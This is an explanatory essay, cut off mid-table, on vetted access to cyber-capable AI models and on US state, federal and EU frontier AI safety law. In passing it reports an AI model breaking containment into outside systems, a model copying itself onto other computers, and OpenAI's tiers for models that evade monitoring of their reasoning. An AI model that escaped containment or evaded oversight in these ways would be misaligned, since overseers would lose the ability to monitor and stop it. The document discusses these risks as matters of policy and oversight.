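Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026 because of the model's hacking ability. It instead gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

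On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The new group covered industries such as power, water and healthcare. Security teams that weren't in this group or the earlier one had to wait until 6 October, when Anthropic opened applications for its Mythos models.

OpenAI's programme was larger early on. In April it grew from a pilot to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, TestingCatalog reported. In August OpenAI divided it into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Blue gives defenders ordinary models that refuse fewer security requests, while Red adds models built for cyber work.

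In July, Google ran a pilot for governments and trusted partners (Google DeepMind, 2026), which it replaced in September with the Fairwind Program. The program has more than 650 participants, according to *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026). They get Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber and CodeMender, software that uses the model to write and check fixes. Google also limited the first release of Gemini 4 Argon, a general-purpose model.

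The admission rules in the table come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, OpenAI and Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*.

| Tier | Who can apply | Main checks | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Identity or business check, description of the work, secure log-ins | No default cap on users; decision due in two days |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations that attack systems with permission | Evidence of skill, background checks, company-controlled devices | Up to 75 users; decision due in two weeks, currently longer |
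| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations testing systems such as power grids | Proof that the tier below isn't enough; review with the US government | Up to 25 users; no target date |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Identity check; individuals also need a physical security key | No specialised cyber models; the newest models keep their standard safeguards |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Separate approval and stronger verification | GPT-6 Cyber needs a further approval |
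| Google: Fairwind | Governments and organisations, through a Google Cloud account team | Checks on security history and ethical record | Internal security teams only |

A restricted product can be a separate model or the same model with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company still sells one underlying model with two sets of safeguards, now as Fable 5.2 for general use and Mythos 5.2 for vetted customers. OpenAI offers both kinds of restricted product. It relaxes the refusals on its ordinary models, and it made GPT-5.6-Cyber by further optimising GPT-5.6 Sol for security work.

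A small company that tests its clients' defences can qualify for Anthropic's Red Team Access with a recognised accreditation or a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws, for discovering a flaw. Without either, it must have been registered for at least a year, publish information about its services and employ at least two certified testers. It must also supply a redacted report, contract or client reference from the past 12 months. Approval initially covers work on the company's own systems. To use Claude for clients, the company needs a second approval for each service, and its staff must review everything the client receives.

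A competent small firm could meet these conditions. A new one would find it harder, although credit for finding a single flaw could be enough. Anthropic gives applicants a lower tier, if they qualify for it, while it considers them for a higher one.

Helton's *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* compares this vetting with the checks banks make on their customers. Both attach a real identity to an account, which discourages criminals and makes them easier to trace. But criminals can still gain access to an honest employee's account, and a vetted user can turn dishonest. Anthropic therefore keeps records of use by default and bans activities such as extortion and denial-of-service attacks in every tier. OpenAI likewise keeps some safeguards for Red customers.

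### What the defenders found and fixed

The security case for restricted access is that defenders can find and repair flaws before attackers have an equally good tool. Mythos Preview's early discoveries make this plausible. In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, it found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash any machine by connecting to it. In the video software FFmpeg, it found a 16-year-old flaw in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. It also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of a machine. The software's maintainers have repaired all of these flaws.

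Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by June. The partners may have fixed far fewer. Anthropic said the new bottleneck was checking, reporting and repairing the flaws.

OpenAI's staff had similar success on a smaller scale. SiliconANGLE reported that they used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two high-severity flaws in Google's Chrome browser, which Google then patched, and three critical flaws in a popular database.

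Defenders could also do a great deal with models that weren't restricted. CyberScoop reported that Claude Security, a product that then used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.8, had helped patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. At that rate, repairing 10,000 would take:

10,000 ÷ 700 ≈ 14 weeks

The two groups of flaws aren't directly comparable, and a serious flaw in an operating system may take much longer to fix than a simple bug in a company's own code. Users also have to install the fix. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw, so publishing a patch can put people who update slowly at greater risk. A head start of a few months is therefore useful to defenders, but it doesn't leave them much spare time.

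Many of the benefits reach companies outside the programmes. Everyone who updates OpenBSD gets the fix, whether or not they have access to Mythos. But an excluded bank gets no help with software it wrote itself, because nobody else is looking for flaws in it. The case for a short partner list is therefore stronger for widely shared software than for private systems.

Anthropic accepts that the list has to grow, and wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Each additional user creates another opportunity for misuse or theft. That is a reason to expand access in stages, but not to limit it to a few hundred large companies.

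### How long the head start lasts

The advantage over attackers depends largely on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's monitoring. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far these models trail the leading closed ones. For each open model, it looked for earlier closed models with similar scores and compared the release dates.

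AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw or taking a program apart to see how it works. It also tested models in simulated computer networks. Attacking one of these networks took 32 steps, which would have taken a human expert about 20 hours. The networks had no active defenders, so the results don't show how well a model would attack a well-protected company.

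GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well on the separate tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In the simulated networks it was closer to Opus 4.5, released seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI therefore estimated a gap of four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for models released through most of 2025. AISI considered the network result weaker evidence because it had fewer network tests.

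If Mythos Preview's lead lasted as long, open models would have matched it between early August and early November 2026. AISI warned against this sort of prediction because Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made unusually large jumps in April. Open models could trail by four months when progress is ordinary but take longer to match a sudden advance.

The next strong open-weight model supports this caution. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 was better than GLM-5.2 at turning known Chrome flaws into working attacks, but well behind the leading American models. Its safeguards didn't stop it from helping with attacks. More than three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the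 best open model had not caught up with the American leaders, some of which were newer than Mythos Preview.

The older gap of six to ten months may be a better guide to a jump of this size. By that estimate, Mythos Preview's lead would end between October 2026 and February 2027. In June, Anthropic similarly expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within six to twelve months, and thought some might release them without adequate safeguards.

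The partners' advantage over other defenders lasted about as long. Anthropic opened applications for Mythos models 182 days after it announced Mythos Preview. A security team that had to wait until October might therefore have received the tool only a few months before attackers got something comparable, or at about the same time. In the meantime it could use other models, including those OpenAI offered through its larger programme, but Anthropic's restriction took up much of the time that excluded defenders needed to prepare.

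Attackers won't need much money once open models catch up. A run in AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with the Claude models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open model.

### The competition case

A short period of exclusive access to a model can affect the market after it ends. Suppose two companies of similar skill compete for a contract to check a hospital's software. One has Mythos Preview and finds several serious flaws in a sample of the code. The other finds none because its model refuses to test whether a suspected flaw is exploitable. The hospital hires the first company for three years. The second company gets Mythos Preview six months later, but the contract still has two and a half years left.

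A company excluded from the strongest models would need to train a frontier model itself or find another developer willing to sell it one. Even a company with access to the standard models may lose time to refusals. Axios reported that many cyber defenders had been meeting high refusal rates as developers tried to keep cyber capabilities from attackers.

Security companies treat access as a selling point, which suggests that they expect customers to care about it. Elisity, which sells software for dividing networks into protected sections, advertised that it was the first company in its market to announce its participation in Anthropic's verification programme. *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that ArmorCode also publicised its acceptance. Both companies are specialised, so the programmes didn't reserve access for the largest companies.

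The clearest complaint about unequal treatment came from banking. Large American banks had access to Mythos Preview first, and on 21 April Joachim Nagel, the head of Germany's central bank, called for all institutions to have it, to keep competition fair and prevent misuse. Reuters' *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say* reported the same day that Anthropic expected to give European and British banks access within days or weeks, after security checks. Staged checks could explain a delay of that length, but not why American banks came first.

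Founding partners also got better terms in October, when Anthropic moved existing Glasswing members into Specialized Access, its highest tier. New applicants must show that Red Team Access is not enough for their work, and Anthropic advises most operators of critical infrastructure that they don't need the top tier. Keeping partners who had already passed security checks is reasonable, but a newcomer has to justify access that an established competitor received automatically.

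The strongest competition concern is that the developers of restricted models also sell security products. Anthropic's Claude Security, for example, now runs on Mythos 5.2. Outside vendors can currently apply to build defensive products with Anthropic's restricted models only if their customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. This rule has a good safety reason, since it prevents a vetted company from passing the model on to people Anthropic hasn't checked, but it also gives Anthropic control over which products compete with its own.

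OpenAI bans Daybreak customers from reselling access, but has a separate partner programme for security companies that want to build on its models. It reviews applicants and contacts those whose work it considers a good fit. Google sends Fairwind applicants to their Cloud account team and directs organisations that aren't yet customers to a page about getting started with Google Cloud. Google may find its own customers easier to vet, but it could also use Fairwind to win cloud business. Seeing how Google treated a company that refused to move its work to Google Cloud would help show how much access to Fairwind depends on buying cloud services.

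These concerns don't show that the developers intended to exclude competitors. Anthropic's launch partners included Google and Microsoft, which also develop AI models, and CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security services. But Google and Amazon, another partner, are investors in Anthropic, so including them is weaker evidence of neutrality than including an unconnected competitor would be.

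Competition law normally lets a company choose its customers, so an excluded firm would struggle to challenge its exclusion. In the United States, it would usually have to show that the developer has, or could gain, monopoly power. In 1985, the Supreme Court upheld a judgment against an Aspen ski company that gave up sales by ending a joint lift ticket with a smaller competitor, without a convincing business reason. In 2004, the court described that case as close to the limit of what the law covers. Anthropic could cite a real security reason for restricting access, and could point to OpenAI and Google as alternative suppliers.

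European law may be somewhat more favourable to the excluded firm. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on Google's refusal to make Android Auto, its software for car screens, work with an app for charging electric cars. It held that a dominant company that opens a platform to outsiders may be abusing its position if it refuses one of them, even if the outsider could manage without the platform. The company can defend the refusal if access would compromise the platform's security. A European security vendor could make a similar argument about a restricted model, but it would have to prove that the developer was dominant.

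### Safety, computing power and rivalry

A shortage of computing power could have influenced the release of Mythos Preview, which had a high price and no version for the general public. But a shortage can't easily explain the restriction on Mythos 5.2, because Anthropic sells the same underlying model to everyone as Fable 5.2, and an ordinary request should take about the same computing power under either name.

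Price is a separate barrier. Suppose a company uses 100 million input tokens and 10 million output tokens to inspect its code. With Mythos Preview, at the prices Anthropic set for use after the credits ran out, this would cost:

(100 × $25) + (10 × $125) = $3,750

The inspection would cost $1,200 with Mythos 5.2, which starts at $8 and $40. A small security company could afford a single inspection with either model, so the admission rules matter more than the price in that case, but the price and the credits matter more for a large company that checks its code every day. If the first 50 or so partners had shared the initial $100 million equally, each would have received about $2 million, but Anthropic intended part of it for later participants. Anthropic also donated another $4 million to open-source security organisations. OpenAI offers subsidised access to infrastructure operators, non-profits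 and open-source maintainers, but doesn't guarantee that applicants will receive anything (*Apply for Daybreak access credits*).

Even approved customers can lose access for reasons unrelated to their conduct. In June a US government directive against foreign use led Anthropic to disable Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all users, frustrating its cyber and technology customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026).

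OpenAI's dispute with Cursor is a useful comparison because rivalry is a more obvious explanation for it. Cursor's coding tool lets programmers use models from several developers. SpaceX, which develops the ChatGPT competitor Grok, bought Cursor. In August 2026, OpenAI cited the acquisition when it announced that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models, and it proposed a cut-off date of 12 November.

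A change of owner at Cursor could create a legitimate concern, for example if a competitor closely observed how OpenAI's models perform or used their answers to train its own. But removing the models from Cursor would do little to keep dangerous abilities from attackers, because programmers could still use the models elsewhere. The case is also closer to the Aspen dispute than Glasswing is, because OpenAI planned to end an existing business relationship. An American court would still ask whether OpenAI had monopoly power and a good business reason.

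The scope of a restriction is one of the best clues to its purpose. On a test of scientific work, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. A company that uses Fable instead of Mythos for scientific work therefore loses very little. Biology and cyber risks would be a much less convincing explanation for the restriction if Anthropic also held back general coding ability.

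Application records would give better evidence of who benefits from restricted access. Developers could publish how many organisations they accepted and refused in each tier, broken down by size, country and whether the applicant competed with them. An outside evaluator could check a sample of the refusals without revealing confidential security work. The rules would appear to protect security if small firms were refused mainly because they lacked secure systems, and large firms with the same weaknesses were refused too. Evidence that competitors waited months longer than equally secure partners would suggest that the rules were excluding rivals.

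The timing of a developer's rule changes would also help show whether its restrictions are for security. Once anyone can download a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, keeping Mythos Preview from honest defenders protects very little, so a developer restricting access for security would relax its rules as open-weight models catch up. It can still have a good reason to restrict a newer, stronger model, but then its partners get another head start with each release. Faster admission would reduce that advantage, particularly for Red Team Access, where Anthropic already takes longer than its two-week target because of high demand.

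## Safety rules in law and the charge that they protect incumbents

A voluntary framework binds only the company that adopts it, and that company can rewrite it at any time. Legislators in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have turned parts of these frameworks into legal duties for developers of the most powerful models. The duties protect the public from companies that would rather have no framework. They may also protect the companies that wrote the first frameworks from new competitors, which would have to pay for staff and tests that those companies already have.

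### From promises to duties

California acted first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and the state's attorney general enforces it (Morrison Foerster, *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53*, 2025). Newsom had vetoed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, a year earlier.

SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework must explain how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, tests its models against them, protects model weights and responds to incidents. These requirements all come from the voluntary frameworks. Each company still chooses its own thresholds, but a company that breaks its framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature.

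Other frontier developers have lighter duties. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that every developer of a frontier model, whatever its revenue, must publish a report with details such as the model's intended uses and restrictions.

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating amendments that removed the ban, cut the maximum penalties by 90% and brought the text close to California's. Illinois followed with SB 315. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of a federal bill, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, lists SB 315 as closely related to the New York and California laws.

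The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A code of practice published in July 2025 describes in detail how developers can comply. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show another way that it meets the Act's requirements. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
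|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations creates a presumption of systemic risk |
| Revenue test for the fuller duties | Above $500 million a year | Above $500 million a year | None |
| Harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident | The same | No fixed number |
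| Main duties | Publish and follow a framework; report on new models; protect whistleblowers | Publish and follow a framework; report on new models; register with the state | Assess and reduce risks; secure the model; send a framework and model reports to the regulator |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
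| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties in August 2025, fines in August 2026 |

The EU's rules start at a tenth of the number of computing operations that California's and New York's do. An operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication.

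The penalties differ even more. For a company with $65 billion in annual revenue, the largest European fine would be:

3% × $65 billion = $1.95 billion

California would have to prove 1,950 violations to reach the same amount. A company of that size could easily afford a single California penalty, so the law depends more on the embarrassment of a public case than on the fine.

### How OpenAI complies

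OpenAI published a separate document for these laws, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May 2026. It is OpenAI's official framework under California's law and a public summary of the one the company needs under the EU code. OpenAI (2026) called the older Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said that it includes practices beyond the legal minimum.

Much of the legal document repeats the voluntary one. It sorts cyber and weapons capabilities into three tiers, and the upper two are worded almost the same as OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds.

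The laws also made OpenAI address loss of control and harmful manipulation, two dangers for which its voluntary framework has no thresholds. OpenAI sets tiers for loss of control, most of which it calls exploratory. A Tier 2 model can reliably evade several kinds of monitoring, including monitoring of its written reasoning. A Tier 3 model does this while outperforming the best human experts on most complex projects. The EU code requires developers to consider harmful manipulation. OpenAI includes it but sets no tiers, because it thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. The law therefore changed what OpenAI wrote down, although a company could satisfy this part of the document without doing much.

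The legal document also defines harm more broadly. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, while the Preparedness Framework's financial threshold is at least a hundred times higher.

OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance in California and OpenAI Ireland Limited in the EU, where its board oversees systemic risk. OpenAI must review the document every year and publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days.

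Having two documents could make OpenAI's more specific promises harder to enforce. California penalises a company for breaking its "frontier AI framework", and OpenAI has now designated the new document as that framework. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex relied on the Preparedness Framework's rule about safeguards for High models. A similar complaint today would have to rely on the new document, in which OpenAI promises to tailor safeguards to the risk but doesn't assign particular safeguards to each tier.

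Anthropic has also written a compliance document for SB 53 that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes this as a sign that companies will prepare one document for the law and another that they actually use. There may be a less cynical explanation, since lawyers often advise companies to promise regulators only what they are certain to deliver. Either way, the more ambitious promises stay voluntary.

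### The capture argument

David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote on X in October 2025 that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He held the company mainly responsible for a wave of state regulation that he thought was hurting startups. In October 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had accused Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei of "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry". The same month, Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain, told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large companies were spreading fear of human extinction because they "would rather not have to try to compete with open source".

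Sacks worries about cost, which a large company can absorb more easily than a startup. LeCun and Ng worry mainly about open models. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't monitor its users or close their accounts, so a law that held it responsible for everything users later did might make open release impossible, however much the developer spent.

The argument that safety rules protect incumbents was strongest in 2023, when Altman asked the US Senate to create an agency that would license the most capable models. An agency that can refuse a licence can keep a competitor out of the market. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require no licence and let developers publish model weights, so neither law does what LeCun and Ng feared most.

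A law that makes few demands at first can become more demanding, however. *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that OpenAI warned California's lawmakers against creating the "CEQA of AI innovation". CEQA, the state's 1970 environmental review law, seemed a simple requirement at first but led to years of litigation over new housing. The worry has some basis in SB 53, which requires a state department to recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. But extending the law to small startups would take a new vote in the legislature.

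Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a conservative commentary, makes a newer version of the accusation, arguing that Amodei wants the government to rely on auditors with financial and personal ties to Anthropic. It gives no example of an evaluator treating the company leniently, and METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk reports is evidence against such leniency. But only a few organisations can do this work, and many of their staff know people at the companies they evaluate, so a law that relied on them would need strict conflict-of-interest rules.

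### What a fixed cost does

Suppose that writing a framework, carrying out the assessments and preparing the reports costs every developer $2 million a year. This figure is invented.

| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| $10 million | 20% |
| $500 million | 0.4% |
| $65 billion | about 0.003% |

Without exemptions, this law would strongly favor incumbents. A startup that had to spend a fifth of its revenue on compliance might have to give up building its own models, while the cost would be a tiny share of the largest company's revenue.

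The exemptions remove most of this effect. The $10 million company has no obligations under SB 53 unless it trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, which few companies of that size could afford. If investors paid for such a model, the company would have to publish a basic report and disclose serious incidents, but it wouldn't need the full framework. A company with revenue just above $500 million still pays about 130 times as much relative to its revenue as one with $65 billion, but a cost of 0.4% of revenue is unlikely to decide whether it survives.

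Neither California nor any developer seems to have published an estimate of what SB 53 costs a company. If the true figure were ten times higher, at $20 million, the company with $500 million in revenue would pay 4% of it. This could matter to a company losing money, so the argument that the law doesn't protect incumbents depends on the cost being fairly low as well as on the exemptions.

Anthropic may pay even less than the table suggests. Albergotti reports that the company supported SB 53 on the ground that the law would formalise what it and other AI companies already did. If Anthropic was already spending the $2 million, the law costs it nothing extra, while a competitor without a framework must pay the full amount, which is a mild example of raising rivals' costs.

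In exchange, Anthropic gave up the freedom to abandon its framework. In June 2025 Amodei argued that companies' incentives to disclose such information might change as models became more powerful, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. The law also binds Anthropic's main competitors, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but they are large enough to pay a $2 million compliance bill easily, so it would be a poor way for Anthropic to hurt them.

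Revenue is an imperfect test for exemption, because a laboratory with billions of dollars in investment could train a very powerful model before it had anything to sell. The Canary Institute's *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* (2026) calls this the "Ilya loophole", after Ilya Sutskever, whose company Safe Superintelligence reached a valuation of $32 billion.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, partly closes this gap by also counting what a company spends. A "large" developer is one that has trained a frontier model and, over 36 months, has taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. At the lower edge, that is roughly $17 million in revenue and $333 million in spending each year. The same $2 million would be:

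2 ÷ 17 ≈ 12% of revenue

2 ÷ 333 ≈ 0.6% of spending

The second figure better indicates what such a company can afford. But the bill's framework and audit requirements apply only to companies that meet both conditions, so a laboratory with no revenue would be exempt however much it spent.

Anthropic's June 2026 proposal would cover that laboratory. It would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

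These laws could still affect small companies. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts the computing power used in a model's original training as well as in later modifications. On one reading, a startup that slightly adapts someone else's open model would become a frontier developer if the model took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, even though the startup did almost none of that training. The base tier has no minimum revenue, so the startup would have to publish a report and disclose incidents. The drafters could fix this by counting only the computing power that the startup itself used.

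Customers might also make small AI suppliers produce documents that no law requires of them. In *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Baker Botts advises businesses to ask their AI suppliers about safety testing and incident reporting, and expects such questions to influence future contracts.

Exemptions for small companies also leave part of the danger uncovered, because a weapon made with a small company's model could kill as many people as one made with Google's. Computing-power thresholds are meant to cover dangerous models regardless of who makes them, but better methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could raise the size thresholds by regulation but couldn't lower them. This spares small firms as computing gets cheaper, but Congress would have to act if a dangerous model fell below the thresholds.

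### The opposite charge

Other critics accuse AI companies of using weak rules to block stronger ones, mainly through preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. A company that dislikes California's rules, for example, could support a mild federal law that cancels them and stops any state from passing tougher ones.

Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, made this accusation about an earlier draft of the House bill. She told Gizmodo that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" (*New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation*).

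The FRONTIER Act grew out of that draft. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with four co-sponsors. One of them, Scott Franklin, said it would cover only the "handful of companies" with the most powerful models (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

The bill would go further than the state laws. Large developers would need an independent audit every year. The very largest, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over 36 months, would also need a licensed evaluator to assess their safeguards continuously. The Canary Institute estimates about five companies are in this top tier. Most violations would cost up to $1 million per day. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model, including one a company used only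 internally, and defying such an order could cost $10 million per day.

In return, states could no longer impose new duties on developers concerning independent audits, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. The Canary Institute warns that if a court struck down the federal transparency rules, the ban on state rules might remain in force. It also regrets that the sponsors left out the earlier draft's protection for whistleblowers.

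On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a different bill, which Anthropic had been circulating among congressional offices. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the bill's terms and the reaction to it.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model | The Secretary of Commerce, for 45 days provisionally or 90 days after a full finding; the company can then appeal | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks and proves its case |
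| Scale of harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | The same |
| Source of the harm | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons, serious crimes by a model acting alone, or loss of control | A biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control |
| Evaluators | Need a licence, which the government can revoke | Register with the government, but need no licence |
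| Detailed rules | Officials must write minimum requirements within 180 days | Officials have almost no power to write rules |
| State laws | Overrides them on transparency, audits and incident reporting | Overrides them in the same areas; critics say it also stops states from suspending a model |

The draft's provision for stopping a model drew the most anger. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the Commerce Department would have to show that nothing else could prevent an imminent catastrophe. A judge would then have to consider the harm to the developer. Calvin, quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thought passing the bill would leave people less protected than they are now.

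The delay could matter a great deal if a model were copying itself onto other computers. Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce could act immediately and defend its decision afterwards, but under Anthropic's draft it would first have to persuade a judge. Judges can issue emergency orders within hours, but only if the government already has good evidence, and that evidence might come mainly from the evaluator the company hired.

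The other serious weakness is that evaluators don't need a licence. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI argued that they would compete to offer companies the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Critics should prefer a licence that requires independence from the industry, whether they suspect Anthropic of favouring friendly evaluators or of wanting weak evaluations. The FRONTIER Act includes such a licence and orders an annual report on whether evaluators remain independent. The independence standard might be hard to meet, though, because a government could decide that an evaluator using a developer's models for free isn't independent enough.

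Some of the criticism applies to both texts. Anthropic's draft would prevent any other federal agency from suspending a model, and the FRONTIER Act would likewise make Commerce the only federal authority that could restrict one because of imminent catastrophic risk. Bullock called Anthropic's version "pretty reasonable" and found some improvements in it, including better access to information for evaluators, but he still considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act in important ways.

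Anthropic also had reasons to distrust officials with broad powers. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the Trump administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced it in June to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. A company with this experience might want a judge involved even if it sincerely feared its own models. The experience could justify requiring the government to go to court, but it doesn't explain why evaluators should need no licence.

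The draft is hardest to reconcile with Anthropic's position from June. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that preemption should be "surgical", and CNA quotes the company as saying that states should keep "full authority to legislate" if there is no strong federal law. Its June framework was stricter, saying Congress should override state laws only if the federal rules were at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, argued that the draft did not meet this condition and was weaker than existing state laws on internal use and reporting deadlines.

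### Anthropic's revision and the five principles

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied within days in a statement that thezvi reproduces in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino promised to rewrite the preemption provision to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate whether a laboratory can shut down a model. He said the company was also considering stricter incident reporting and ways to stop "evaluator shopping", in which a developer looks for the evaluator most likely to approve its model.

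He defended the court petition in principle, but accepted that the standard of proof shouldn't be so high that the government could never use its power. He also defended the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, which Anthropic had taken from California's law, though he said it was probably time to re-evaluate them.

thezvi objected that an incident like the attack on Hugging Face would trigger nothing under those thresholds. This is only partly right. Cimino explained that the draft would require a developer to report a model that broke containment and got into outside systems, so the attack would probably have been reportable. The thresholds would apply if the government wanted to stop the model. Even then, it wouldn't have to wait for anyone to die, but it would have to show that harm on that scale was imminent, which would have been difficult after an attack that caused far less damage.

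No revised bill seems to have appeared by early December. Instead, on 30 November, Amodei published an outline for legislation with five principles:

1. Developers would assess the risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as before release. They would disclose serious incidents publicly.
2. Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would test the models. The government could block release, training or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
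3. Evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's.
4. Developers would wait before using a much more capable model to improve future models. Amodei suggested 60 to 90 days, Asianet Newsable reported.
5. The government could block training or use if a model's capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

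The second principle answers two of the main objections to the October draft. It calls for licensed evaluators, and Hot Air's summary says the power to block models would be subject to a "defined administrative process", which sounds closer to the FRONTIER Act than to a court petition. Amodei also wrote that federal law should mainly set minimum standards, with states free to go further in most areas. He opposed weakening liability in any way, so a company that followed every rule could still have to pay for harm caused by its carelessness.

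The essay is much stronger than the draft, but it is an outline. "Most areas" could still exclude the three areas in which the draft would override state law. Companies usually fight over definitions and standards of proof, and an outline can leave both open. Anthropic could remove much of this doubt by publishing a complete bill.

The last two principles would restrict the leading companies more than anything in the state laws does. Like the shared perplexity limits that OpenAI proposed, a waiting period would keep the leaders from overtaking each other but could let companies further back catch up, if their models weren't capable enough for the wait to apply. It would therefore probably burden the leaders most, unlike a fixed compliance cost.

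Some lawmakers think that even these principles are too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban "superintelligent" AI permanently. Amodei opposes a ban or a full pause, so he wants weaker rules than they do, though some of his reasons are unrelated to business, such as the danger of authoritarian states building powerful AI first.

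### What the companies lobbied for

Most large AI companies did not support the bills that would have kept out smaller ones, which suggests that they did not want regulation for that purpose.

| Measure | Anthropic | Other large companies and trade groups |
|---|---|---|
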